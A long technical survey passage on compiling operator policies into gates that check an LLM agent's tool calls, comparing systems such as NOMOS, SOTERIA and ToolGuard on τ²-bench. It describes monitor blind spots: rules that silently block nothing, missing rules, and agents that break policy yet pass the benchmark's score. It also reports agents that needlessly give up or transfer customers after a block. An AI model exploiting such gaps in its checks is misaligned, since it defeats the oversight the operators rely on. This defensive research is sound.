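Game descriptions are shorter in a specialised language such as Ludii than in Python, but the language is less familiar to the models. Tanaka and Simo-Serra (2024), in *Grammar-based Game Description Generation using Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B, a small model, translate 100 games with short descriptions into Ludii. When the model wrote the Ludii code directly, only 27% of the games compiled.

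They improved this by using Ludii's grammar, which formally defines valid text in the language. The model first selects the grammar rules the game needs and then writes the description. A parser finds the longest valid beginning of that description and lists the symbols that could come next, and the model picks one and continues. The same researchers trained an even smaller model in *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (Tanaka and Simo-Serra, 2025), with rewards for valid grammar and for similarity to the correct game.

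| Method | Compiles | Playable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, direct | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with grammar | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B with grammar and fine-tuning | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B with rewards | 71.3% | 70.3% |

The result in the last row comes from a different set of test games, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Training that model required correct descriptions of 410 games, but once trained, it needs only the text of a new game.

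The grammar method's results without fine-tuning also depended on having similar examples. Each prompt included three translated games from the same category as the test game. With examples from other categories, the share of outputs that compiled fell from 64% to 36%. A similar drop could occur with a policy that resembles nothing the model has seen.

A playable game can still differ from the one described in the text, so Tanaka and Simo-Serra also compared features of each generated game with the original, including how much of the board players used in random matches. The best method for Llama 3 had an average difference of 0.33, with each unplayable game counted as 1. Unplayable games account for about 0.30 of that, so the playable ones must have been close to their originals, with an average difference of roughly 0.05. However, a missing rule that random players rarely encounter would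 barely change this measure.

The gap between code that ran and code that was correct was larger in *Mage* (2026), which had four models turn descriptions into code for game scenes. With direct translation, 43% of the scenes ran, but none contained the labels for gameplay objects that the reference versions had. Świechowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote coherent descriptions in a language like GDL but made more errors as the descriptions grew longer.

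Having the model write less code can limit such errors. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024), the model receives an example and writes only the part specific to each game, which is combined with a general solver supplied in advance. Similarly, a shop could reuse tested code for records and authentication and have a model translate only the policy's conditions into code.

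Most of these translation tests used small models or ones from early 2025, so current models would probably do considerably better. Checking whether a particular translation is correct is a harder problem.

### Checking a translation without a referee

Some faults can be found without knowing the true rules. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) runs each generated game through 100 random sequences of play to see whether it crashes. To test the rules, it has a stronger model read the description and write about five short examples of play, which the code must reproduce. This still left room for shortcuts, so the researchers had to add a penalty for placeholder code. If the stronger model misreads a rule, its examples will contain the same mistake.

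A second, independent translation gives more protection. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol and Opus 4.8 jointly write rule texts and code for 20 games, and checked each model's output against the other's before accepting a game.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) began with 50 games that already had rulebooks and working code, and had a model from a different family rebuild each game from the rulebook alone. The comparison flagged 82 differences, and the researchers replayed matches to investigate each one. Together with the other checks, this uncovered one bug in the original code, which affected about 1% of matches, and a number of problems with the rulebooks' wording, mostly missing details. The researchers revised the rulebooks of 34 games.

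An operator could have two models separately translate a refund policy into code and run both versions on the same invented cases. If one version treats a single "yes" from a customer as approval for two refunds and the other doesn't, the policy probably doesn't specify which is right, and staff can decide what it should mean. As with two game engines, comparing the versions won't reveal a mistake they share, but staff can still catch it with tests written from their own knowledge of the policy.

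## Studies of policies compiled into checks on tool calls

Policy compilation translates operator rules from prose into checks that a gate can run. In the game studies, researchers could compare a translation with a correct program, but a shop's policy exists only as prose, so they have looked for other ways to find faults in a compiled policy. Most have used τ²-bench, whose retail policy supplied the rules for the refund desk.

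### How τ²-bench tests an agent

The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a phone company. Barres and colleagues gave the airline 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its agent has six tools that read records and six that change them.

A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent never sees. In one retail task, the customer asks when an order will arrive. If the order has not shipped, he wants to remove an air purifier. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. The script does not tell him what the shop allows, so the agent has to work it out from the policy.

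The benchmark scores retail and airline tasks mainly by comparing the final database with the one a correct solution would produce. This shows where a refund went, but not whether the customer said "yes" first. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the phone company. The policy requires several checks before the agent changes a customer's data plan, but the score depends only on the change itself, so an agent can break the policy and still pass the task.

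### From a sentence to a check

The most detailed study of translation faults comes from Yu and colleagues. Their compiler, NOMOS, works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary code tests every candidate, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that a majority of the five samples agree on.
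4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The airline's policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." It ends up as this rule:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       forbidden
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tools:      update_reservation_flights
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The language model chose the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` from a list of 34 that people had prepared for the three domains, and did not write the code behind it. For each condition, they had also recorded which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. The compiler is therefore only partly automatic, and it cannot express a clause whose condition is missing from the list.

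When the agent tries to change a reservation, the gate looks up the cabin class in its recorded facts. These facts come only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent cannot satisfy a condition by claiming that it holds. If the cabin class is basic economy, the gate blocks the call and returns an error with the rule and the policy sentence it came from. The agent can then try something else.

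The type of rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. A "forbidden" rule lets the call through, because the gate has no evidence that the condition holds. A "precondition" rule, such as one requiring a customer's confirmation, blocks the call until the gate has evidence that the condition holds. Rule writers face the same choice in GDL, where a refund rule with `~flagged(O)` permits a refund if nobody has recorded a flag, while one with `checked(O)` blocks it until somebody has recorded a check.

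The basic-economy rule blocked too much. The tool `update_reservation_flights` also changes the cabin, and another part of the policy allows a basic-economy customer to move to a better cabin on the same flights. Yu and colleagues ran the finished rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The basic-economy rule blocked 15 calls, all cabin changes, and at least four of these refusals were wrong. A language model acting as judge flagged the other 11 calls for reasons outside the gate's rules, such as how the agent had presented the price. The rules the team had written by hand for comparison contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.

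### Faults in the candidate rules

The language model in this study was Gemma 4 26B, which is small enough to run on an operator's own computers. It proposed 79 candidates for the airline and 53 for the shop. Yu and colleagues call a fault structural if the rule names real tools but cannot work properly with them:

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
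| Check reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| Confirmation required for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| Rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **All structural faults** | **29 (37%)** | **7 (13%)** |
| Too few samples agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicate of another candidate | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

The tests for these faults are simple comparisons between lists of names. The self-blocking candidates were versions of the authentication rule that deadlocked the refund desk. The compiler knows that `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip` can satisfy the condition, so it removes these two tools from the rule:

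tools the rule blocks = tools the model listed − tools that can satisfy the condition

The agent can then authenticate the customer, and the rule still protects the other tools.

A rule causes problems when it needs an argument that the tool call does not contain. One retail clause tells the agent to collect all the items in a list before changing them. The model also applied this clause to the tools for changing an order's address and payment method, which do not take a list of items. A check on a value that a tool never receives would always block that tool, so the compiler removes the tool from the rule.

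The same fault can make a rule useless. Yu and colleagues compiled policies for AgentDojo, a test of attacks hidden in the data that an agent reads. One rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients. It checked an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool's argument is named `recipients`. The condition therefore never held, and the rule blocked nothing. Customers would not complain to the operator about a fault like this, because every legitimate call still works.

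A condition that nothing can satisfy is a fault of the domain as a whole. The airline in the benchmark has no authentication tool, so a rule that requires authentication would block its tools forever. Requiring confirmation for lookups is less harmful. The model applied the confirmation rule to eight airline tools that only read or calculate, so the agent would have needed a "yes" to check a flight's status.

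#### How to read the percentages

Yu and colleagues write that only 10 of the 79 airline candidates survive. Of the 69 that did not, 42 were duplicates from the five samples, and the compiler rejected the other 27.

The 37% is likewise a share of candidates, not of distinct rules, so a single misunderstanding can count more than once. Misunderstanding one insurance clause accounts for five of the eight argument faults. The percentages also come from only two policies and one fairly small model. Other researchers can inspect the finished rules but cannot rerun the compiler, because Yu and colleagues have not released it.

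A larger commercial model did better but still had the problem. It proposed 91 candidate rules for the airline, and the compiler rejected six because they read a missing argument. Another faulty rule passed the compiler and failed only when the gate retested its rules while loading them. That rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have blocked every call.

Yu and colleagues also measured what the gate would have contained without the tests. They generated new candidates and ran the compiler on the same set with the tests on and off. With all the tests on, it produced eight airline rules and four retail rules, all of which could function. With the tests off, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could not function. However, they defined a broken rule by three of the faults that the compiler looks for, so a rule that works but has the wrong meaning,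 like the one for basic economy, counted as sound.

### Why a playability test misses these faults

A policy compiler's faults rarely leave anyone without a legal move, so the refund desk stays playable with each of these:

| Fault | Playable? | Can Ana get her refund? |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up` requires authentication | Yes | No |
| `look_up` requires a valid payment method, which is not among its arguments | Yes | No |
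| `refund` requires a manager's approval, which no move can give | Yes | No |
| `look_up` requires a confirmation | Yes | Yes, in four joint moves instead of three |
| The check on the payment method reads a misspelt argument and never applies | Yes | Yes, even to the wrong method |

In every row, the agent can still wait or close the case, but the first three faults make the desk unwinnable. The fourth only causes delay, because Ana's "yes" lasts for one move and she has to give it once for the lookup and again for the refund. The last fault leaves the game playable and winnable, and only a test with a forbidden refund would reveal it.

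The rule that blocked all 14 airline tools comes closest to a failure of playability, but the agent could still have messaged the customer.

### A rule with its meaning reversed

The phone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. During development, the compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. The rule passed every structural test because it named a real tool, with possible arguments and a possible condition.

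Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that had worked without a gate. In the conversations where the agent completed its task, they counted how many calls to each tool each rule would have blocked. The test flags a rule if it would have blocked at least 90% of the calls to a tool.

| Tool under the reversed rule | Calls in successful conversations | Blocked |
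|---|---|---|
| `send_payment_request` | 49 | 47 (95.9%) |
| `resume_line` | 44 | 0 |

The same ban is correct for `resume_line`, the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The repair should therefore remove only the other tool from the rule, because deleting the whole rule would also remove a useful protection.

One success is weak evidence that the test is reliable, especially since this case also influenced the threshold. Yu and colleagues chose 90% instead of 100% because the faulty rule blocked 47 of the 49 calls. The test can also miss a rule that is wrong only some of the time, because such a rule can stay below the threshold. The test raised no alarm for the final airline and retail rules, yet those rules would have blocked 31 of 43 calls (72%) to the tool that changes flights. The basic-economy rule, which had wrongly refused at least four cabin changes, covers this tool.

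The replay can test a rule only on the tool calls that appear in the recordings. No successful airline conversation included a call to the tool that issues compensation certificates, so that part of the confirmation rule went untested. The replay also detects only excessive blocking, so it cannot be used to find a rule that blocks too little.

A reversed rule can both block permitted calls and allow forbidden ones. Suppose a translator writes `~true(confirmed(O, M))` in the refund rule, so that a refund is legal only if the customer has *not* agreed to it. Replaying Ana's successful case would expose the fault, because the gate would block her refund. The gate would also allow a refund she had never agreed to, and testing for that requires a conversation in which the agent attempts such a refund.

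### Two rules that deadlock together

The structural tests examine each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own list of conditions, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

It is easy to write a pair like this by accident. Suppose the refund desk gets a new tool, `view`, which opens an order. The fraud team wants the agent to open an order before looking up the customer, so that it can compare the email addresses. The privacy team wants the agent to authenticate the customer before opening an order. Each request is sensible, and together they give these rules, the first of which replaces the old rule for `look_up`:

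```
legal(agent, look_up(E)) <= true(given(E)) & true(viewed(O))
legal(agent, view(O))    <= true(paid(O, C, M)) & true(authenticated(C))

next(viewed(O)) <= does(agent, view(O))
next(viewed(O)) <= true(viewed(O))
```

The rule for `look_up` requires `viewed`, which the agent can get by calling `view`. The rule for `view` requires `authenticated`, which the agent can get by calling `look_up`. Neither rule blocks the tool that satisfies its own condition, so both pass the test for self-blocking rules. But the agent can never call either tool, because each requires the other to be called first.

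A search over reachable states finds the deadlock. It starts with the initial state, applies every combination of legal moves, and adds each new state to a list. It then does the same for each state on the list until no new states appear. States in which the case is closed are terminal, so the search does not continue from them.

| Joint moves | New open states | New closed states |
|---|---|---|
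| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

The 12 open states differ only in which email addresses the customer has given (none, either one or both) and what the customer has just confirmed (nothing, the gift card or the credit card). Nobody is authenticated in any of the 24 states, and no order is refunded. The search covered everything that can happen, so this proves a refund is impossible. At the original desk, the same search finds Ana's refund after three joint moves.

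The reachability analysis that game engines use for grounding would find this deadlock with less work. At the faulty desk, it starts with the fact that Ana paid by gift card. The first round adds two email addresses, two confirmations and `closed`, and the second adds nothing. Because the analysis can overestimate what is possible but never underestimate it, the absence of `authenticated` proves that it can't be reached.

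The full search is still necessary for facts that lapse. Suppose a refund also required Ana to agree to a fee, and that this agreement, like her confirmation, lasted for one move. She could give either one, but the two would never hold at the same time, so the refund would be impossible. The quicker analysis never drops a fact, so it would treat both as holding and fail to detect that the refund is impossible.

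A full search of a shop with 1,000 orders would be far too large, but an operator can run one on an invented shop with one or two customers. This should find most conflicts between rules, though it could miss one that arises only with more orders.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, apply a similar idea to the agent's plan for a single task. Before the agent calls any tool, a program called Dafny tries to prove that the plan cannot get stuck. Write Σ(s) for everything known at step s, and g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>n</sub> for the conditions on the possible next steps. The proof has to show that

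Σ(s) ⇒ (g<sub>1</sub> ∨ g<sub>2</sub> ∨ … ∨ g<sub>n</sub>)

This means that at least one next step must always be open, a condition with the same form as the playability formula for games. A plan that cancels reservations up to 24 hours old and refuses older ones covers every case, but one that omitted the older reservations would fail. Dafny also checks that every step is reachable and that each tool call meets its requirements, so a refund plan at the deadlocked desk could not pass. However, Dafny would reveal the problem only when a customer was already waiting for a refund.

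### What other checks certify

If a translator overlooks the refund policy's exception for a gift card that the customer already holds, the resulting check can still work and not deadlock with any other check. Methods other than deadlock detection might find the omission, depending on where it occurred.

#### Proofs and contracts

Bhat and colleagues have a language model write a formal specification of the policy, the code for the checks, and proofs that the two agree. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies the result. One of their examples is a retail rule under which the money for a cancelled order must go back to its original source. For a rule like this, the proof would have to show that, for every source and target,

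check(source, target) = true ⇔ target = source

The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do, and people have to read only the specification. But if the specification of the shop's refund rule omits the gift-card exception, a check that also omits it will pass with a valid proof and then refuse refunds that the policy allows.

The policy itself can also be wrong. The phone company's policy let the agent add up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but Bhat and colleagues found from recorded conversations that the tasks required exactly 2 GB. They had to add rules that a faithful translation of the policy would not have included.

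*VeriGuard* (2025) describes a related method in which a language model writes a policy function and formal constraints, and a verifier must prove that the function satisfies them. The constraints form a contract stating what the function may assume about its input and what must be true of its result. According to Yu and colleagues, the system still uses a language model at run time to turn the agent's data into the function's arguments. The proof does not cover that step, so a correct function could receive the wrong payment method.

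#### Comparing two translations

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model translate part of a policy twice. One translation is a list of checks on a sequence of tool calls, such as "a lookup must come before the refund". The other is a model of what each tool call requires and how it changes the situation. The solver Z3 then searches for a sequence of calls on which the two translations disagree.

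It searches for sequences that pass the checks but violate the model, and for sequences that the model allows but any single check rejects. The first kind suggests that the checks are too loose or the model too strict, and the second that the checks are too strict or the model too loose. If only one translation contained the gift-card exception, Z3's example could be a refund to an existing gift card. A language model then proposes a repair, and the search starts again.

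*MANTRA* is designed to produce test cases for agents, but an operator could compare two versions of a gate in the same way. It generated 703 cases from six policies, and 297 passed in both directions after at most five rounds of repair. Anand and colleagues inspected these by hand and removed 12, mostly for technical faults such as requiring an exact string.

Anand and colleagues found no case in which GPT-5.4 had made the same mistake in both translations. This is encouraging, since the same model wrote both, but shared mistakes could still occur in other policies, and ambiguous sentences seem especially likely to cause them. The search also covers only sequences of up to 16 calls, so it would miss a conflict that needs a longer conversation. They say that their method does not fully certify a translation against the original document.

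#### Logical rules with human review

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translate policies into Datalog, a logic language closely related to GDL. Their system, FORGE, was called PCAS in earlier versions of the paper. One of its airline rules blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for any. As in GDL, each set of facts gives exactly one verdict.

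FORGE guarantees that the gate blocks every call that the rules deny, provided that all calls pass through the gate and it has recorded the facts correctly. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation from prose into rules has no such guarantee, so they check that every requirement in the policy has at least one rule and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it. The first check could expose a missing gift-card exception if the reviewer treats the exception as a separate requirement. Other programs can look for rules that contradict or duplicate each other, but they would not find a missing exception because it causes neither problem.

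#### Generated tests

ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, generates separate checking code for each tool. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a language model generates examples that comply with the policy and examples that violate it, and the system turns them into tests and rewrites the code until every test passes. These tests would catch the missing exception if one of the examples involved a gift card the customer already held. But a model that left the exception out of the code may well leave it out of the examples too. Zwerdling and colleagues scored the finished code with 61 separate tests written by people.

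Two papers disagree about whether ToolGuard's checks can read the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that they cannot, which would make it impossible to verify that a customer said "yes". *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that they can use the conversation history. The papers may describe different versions of ToolGuard. An operator can settle the question with one test, in which the agent proposes a refund that the customer has just refused.

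#### Sentences that never became rules

With all these methods, a person must decide whether the formal version means the same as the original sentence. The methods also cannot test a rule that nobody wrote without going back to the policy's text. NOMOS produced candidates from only six of the eight sections in the airline policy and eight of the 12 in the retail policy.

The missing retail rules include one about where refunds may go. The five rules in the finished gate cover authentication, confirmation, order status and the list of items, so a refund to the wrong card passes all of them. The rules that Yu and colleagues had written by hand also missed a refund of this kind, and the team noticed only when it audited them against recorded conversations.

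He and colleagues use the most direct remedy, which is to have a person check the policy clause by clause. The person confirms that each rule about changing records has a formal counterpart, as far as the tool calls can show whether the agent followed the rule, and writes any missing counterparts by hand.

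## Trials of agents whose tool calls are checked

A gate that blocks every forbidden tool call is of little use if the agent then fails to help the customer. To see how agents behave when their calls are checked, Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS, their policy compiler, on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Gemma 4 26B played both the agent and the customer. It attempted each of the 50 airline tasks five times and each of the 114 retail tasks four times, with and without the gate.

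| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| **Violation rate** | **66.3%** | **2.6%** | **30.8%** | **6.9%** |
| Attempts that the gate blocked | – | 226 | – | 208 |
| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

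Most blocked calls, 61% in airline and 84% in retail, were changes that the customer had not confirmed. The violation rate without a gate therefore depends on how many changes one "yes" covers. If it covers a whole batch of announced changes, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% in airline and 13.6% in retail, and the rates with a gate are 2.6% and 5.3%.

Yu and colleagues counted violations by replaying the recorded calls against 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules, which they wrote by hand separately from the rules the gate enforces. An audit of this checker found two missing retail rules, one of them about where refunds may go. Adding them raised the retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The gate had no such rules either, so a count based on its own rules would have missed all of the added violations.

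The two sets are not fully independent, because both wrongly forbid basic-economy customers from changing cabin. That mistake has little effect on the result, as the airline rate before the gate would be 63.5% without the calls it affects.

### Safe completion

The last row of the table shows what Yu and colleagues call safe completion, which counts a task only if the agent finished it without a violation. In retail, the ordinary pass rate fell by 2.2 points with the gate, which could easily be chance. But 52 of the 239 passes without the gate included a violation, compared with 11 of the 229 with it, so safe completion rose by 6.8 points. This gain also depends on how much a "yes" covers. If one confirmation covers a batch, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points and is no longer significant.

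The airline gain in safe completion is significant under both readings. The ordinary pass rate also rose, by 8.4 points. This rise could be chance for a single attempt, but it was significant for passing the same task two, three or four times in a row.

However, an agent that never changed a record could pass up to 48% of the airline tasks, because *PolicyGuide* classifies 24 of the 50 as tasks in which the agent must refuse the request. With the gate, the agent passed 47.6% and made a third as many changes as it did without the gate.

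A second airline trial, with Llama 3.3 70B, shows the same thing more clearly. The gate raised the pass rate from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 conversations). Llama made only 28 state-changing calls across the 250 conversations, so at least 89 of the 117 passes involved no change. The gate had stopped Llama from granting requests that it should have refused. That is valuable to an airline, but the trial gives little evidence about customers with legitimate requests.

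*PolicyGuide* separates the results for ToolGuard, the system that generates checking code for each tool, by whether a task calls for a refusal or a permitted change. Yu and colleagues do not report this split. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, ToolGuard raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on the airline tasks that call for a refusal, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on those that call for a permitted change.

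In a much smaller test, FORGE, the Datalog system from Palumbo and colleagues, raised the number of successful trials from 52 to 88 out of 90, according to Yu and colleagues. The trials covered only six selected tasks, so the gain on a full benchmark could be quite different.

### Planning before the first call

SOTERIA, which He and colleagues published in November 2026, adds a plan to the gate. It works in four steps:

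1. The agent writes a branching plan, using ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a reservation.
2. The program Dafny checks the plan against the rules. If the check fails, the agent sees the error and tries again, up to eight times.
3. The agent carries out the task with the remaining steps of the plan in its prompt. It may depart from them.
4. A monitor checks every call and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another route.

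For example, Dafny rejects a plan that checks only a reservation's age before cancelling it, even if the plan never gets stuck, because the policy also requires the agent to check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip. If the agent runs out of attempts, it uses the best plan it has, and the monitor has to catch any remaining violations.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, with one attempt at each. The tasks were the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a test of long jobs with files and documents. They compared SOTERIA with an unguarded agent, two rule-based monitors and a second model that judged each call. "Safe" again means completed without a violation.

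| Tasks | Model | Unguarded, completed | Unguarded, safe | Best alternative, safe | SOTERIA, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 27.2% | 20.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
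| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 37.7% | 34.2% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

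Opus gained most in retail, mainly because it acted more. Without a plan, it made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one and passed 23 customers on to a human. In one case it used 11 tool calls to identify the customer, order and product, then gave up. With a plan, it completed the same exchange in 11 calls.

In Toolathlon, two of the models completed fewer of the 43 tasks with SOTERIA than without it. Haiku fell from seven to four, and Opus from 13 to eight. Their safe completions rose, Haiku's from two to four and Opus's from five to eight. Which result matters more depends on the rules. Several concern working habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and an operator might prefer a correct file produced by breaking such a rule to no file at all.

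The unguarded agents may also have been weaker than necessary. He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, and Opus completed 64% of the airline tasks. In the *PolicyGuide* trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without guidance passed 72% of the same tasks in all four attempts, though a different model played the customer.

#### Which part helped

He and colleagues added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

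| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, safe | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash, safe | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Plan checked by Dafny | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Checking the agent's plan did not stop the violations, because some plans passed only part of the check and the agent could depart from any plan. The monitor made the largest difference. Gemini's raw completion was 62% both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, so the monitor helped only by removing the violations.

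No version had the monitor without a plan, so the trial doesn't show how much the plan adds once something checks the calls. The nearest comparison is AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, which used a translation of the same rules. With GPT-5.4-mini, it completed 60% of the airline tasks, the same share as SOTERIA, and completed 50% safely. When He and colleagues repeated the trial five times with only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% safe completion and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

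Planning is expensive in conversation because the agent writes a new plan at every turn. It raised the cost of an airline task from 3.1 cents to 12.5 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 32 cents to 80 with Opus. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, SOTERIA cut Opus's cost from 97 cents to 43.

#### What the zero means

SOTERIA's agents had no violations in any of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. He and colleagues scored them with the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they describe no separate checker. For rules about whether a call may go ahead, blocking almost guarantees a count of zero, and the count would still be zero if a rule were missing or wrong. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

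The zero does not cover whether the customer said "yes". None of the 24 airline rules or 33 retail rules on the published list requires it, because the monitor reads the record of tool calls, not the conversation. Most of the blocks in NOMOS's trials came from the rule requiring that "yes". The retail rules also allow a refund to any payment method in the customer's profile, so SOTERIA would let the agent refund Ana's gift-card purchase to a credit card if she had one on file.

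### What agents do after a block

NOMOS's gate explains each block, but the explanation does not always help. In one airline conversation, the customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, and the gate blocked the second call because the first had already used the customer's confirmation. The agent only had to ask her to confirm again, but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred her to a human.

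*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover after a tool call is blocked. Five Qwen models ran on τ²-bench with a gate written in Lean checking their calls. In one condition the agent learned only that its call had not gone through. In the other it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

| | No gate | Block only | Block with reason |
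|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Actions later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Giving agents a reason when a tool call was blocked reduced pointless repetition and helped them recover, though recovery remained rare. Some failures to recover were appropriate, since many blocked actions were ones the policy never allows. The loss in task success was significant when calls were blocked without a reason, but not when a reason was given.

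A program can find the correction for some blocked calls. Sankar and colleagues took the 252 blocks caused by a wrong argument and had Lean search for a similar call that the rules permit. It found one, with a proof, in 88 cases, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method, which at the refund desk means replacing `refund(o1, creditcard)` with `refund(o1, giftcard)`. Ana would still have to agree, because she asked for something else. The search ran after the conversations were over, so nobody yet knows how agents would use such suggestions.

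How much guidance helps also depends on the model. In the trials for *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), guidance on how to continue after a block helped some models considerably, but DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task without it.

### Dead ends that begin with a permitted call

Sometimes the mistake is an earlier call that no rule forbids. Yu and colleagues found an example in the retail tasks, where changing the items in an order rules out further changes to it. Suppose a customer wants a different item and a new delivery address:

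| First call | Second call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the items | Change the address | The second call fails, and the parcel goes to the old address |
| Change the address | Change the items | Both changes succeed |

Both first calls are legal, so a gate approves either one. When the gate later blocks the address change in the first row, its explanation comes too late. Agents lost the address change this way with and without the gate.

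A general game player would be unlikely to make this mistake. It has both the `next` and `legal` rules, so it can simulate both orders before making a real move. If each change is worth 50 points, one order scores 50 and the other 100. Monte Carlo tree search would find the difference within a few simulations, whereas an agent that learns the rules from blocked calls discovers the dead end only after reaching it.

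The player's advantage depends on having a model of what each call does, a score, and the customer's full list of wishes, and an agent may lack these. If the customer mentions the new address only after the agent has changed the items, search cannot help. The agent's best protection is to ask, before changing the items, whether she wants anything else changed.

SOTERIA's plan check covers part of this. It proves that some next step is always open, but it counts a refusal as a proper ending, so a plan that refused every customer would pass that part of the check. In game terms, that part proves playability but not winnability.

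### Duties to act later

A gate can stop an agent from doing something, but some rules require it to do something afterwards. One of the Toolathlon rules says that an agent must read a file back after writing it:

for every write *w* there is a read *r* of the same file, with *w* before *r*

When the agent proposes the write, it has not yet made the later read that the rule requires, so a gate that applied the rule at that moment would block every write. If the gate lets the write through, the agent may never read the file, and the gate will have no forbidden call to block.

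The refund desk would face the same problem if the shop required a receipt after every refund. GDL can turn this duty into a condition on closing the case:

```
legal(agent, send_receipt(O)) <= true(receipt_due(O))
legal(agent, close)           <= ~receipt_owed
receipt_owed                  <= true(receipt_due(O))

next(receipt_due(O)) <= does(agent, refund(O, M))
next(receipt_due(O)) <= true(receipt_due(O)) &
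                        ~does(agent, send_receipt(O))
```

The author would have to replace the old rule for `close` and delete the line that ends the game as soon as the refund goes through. The agent then could not close the case while it owed a receipt. It could still wait forever, though, and a real customer can hang up during the wait.

SOTERIA checks such duties twice. Before the agent acts, Dafny checks that every successful path through the plan includes the later step. When the task ends, the monitor looks for outstanding duties. The second check can report a missing step, but by then the agent has already written the file. The first check is therefore more useful, provided the agent follows the plan.

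### Guiding the whole conversation

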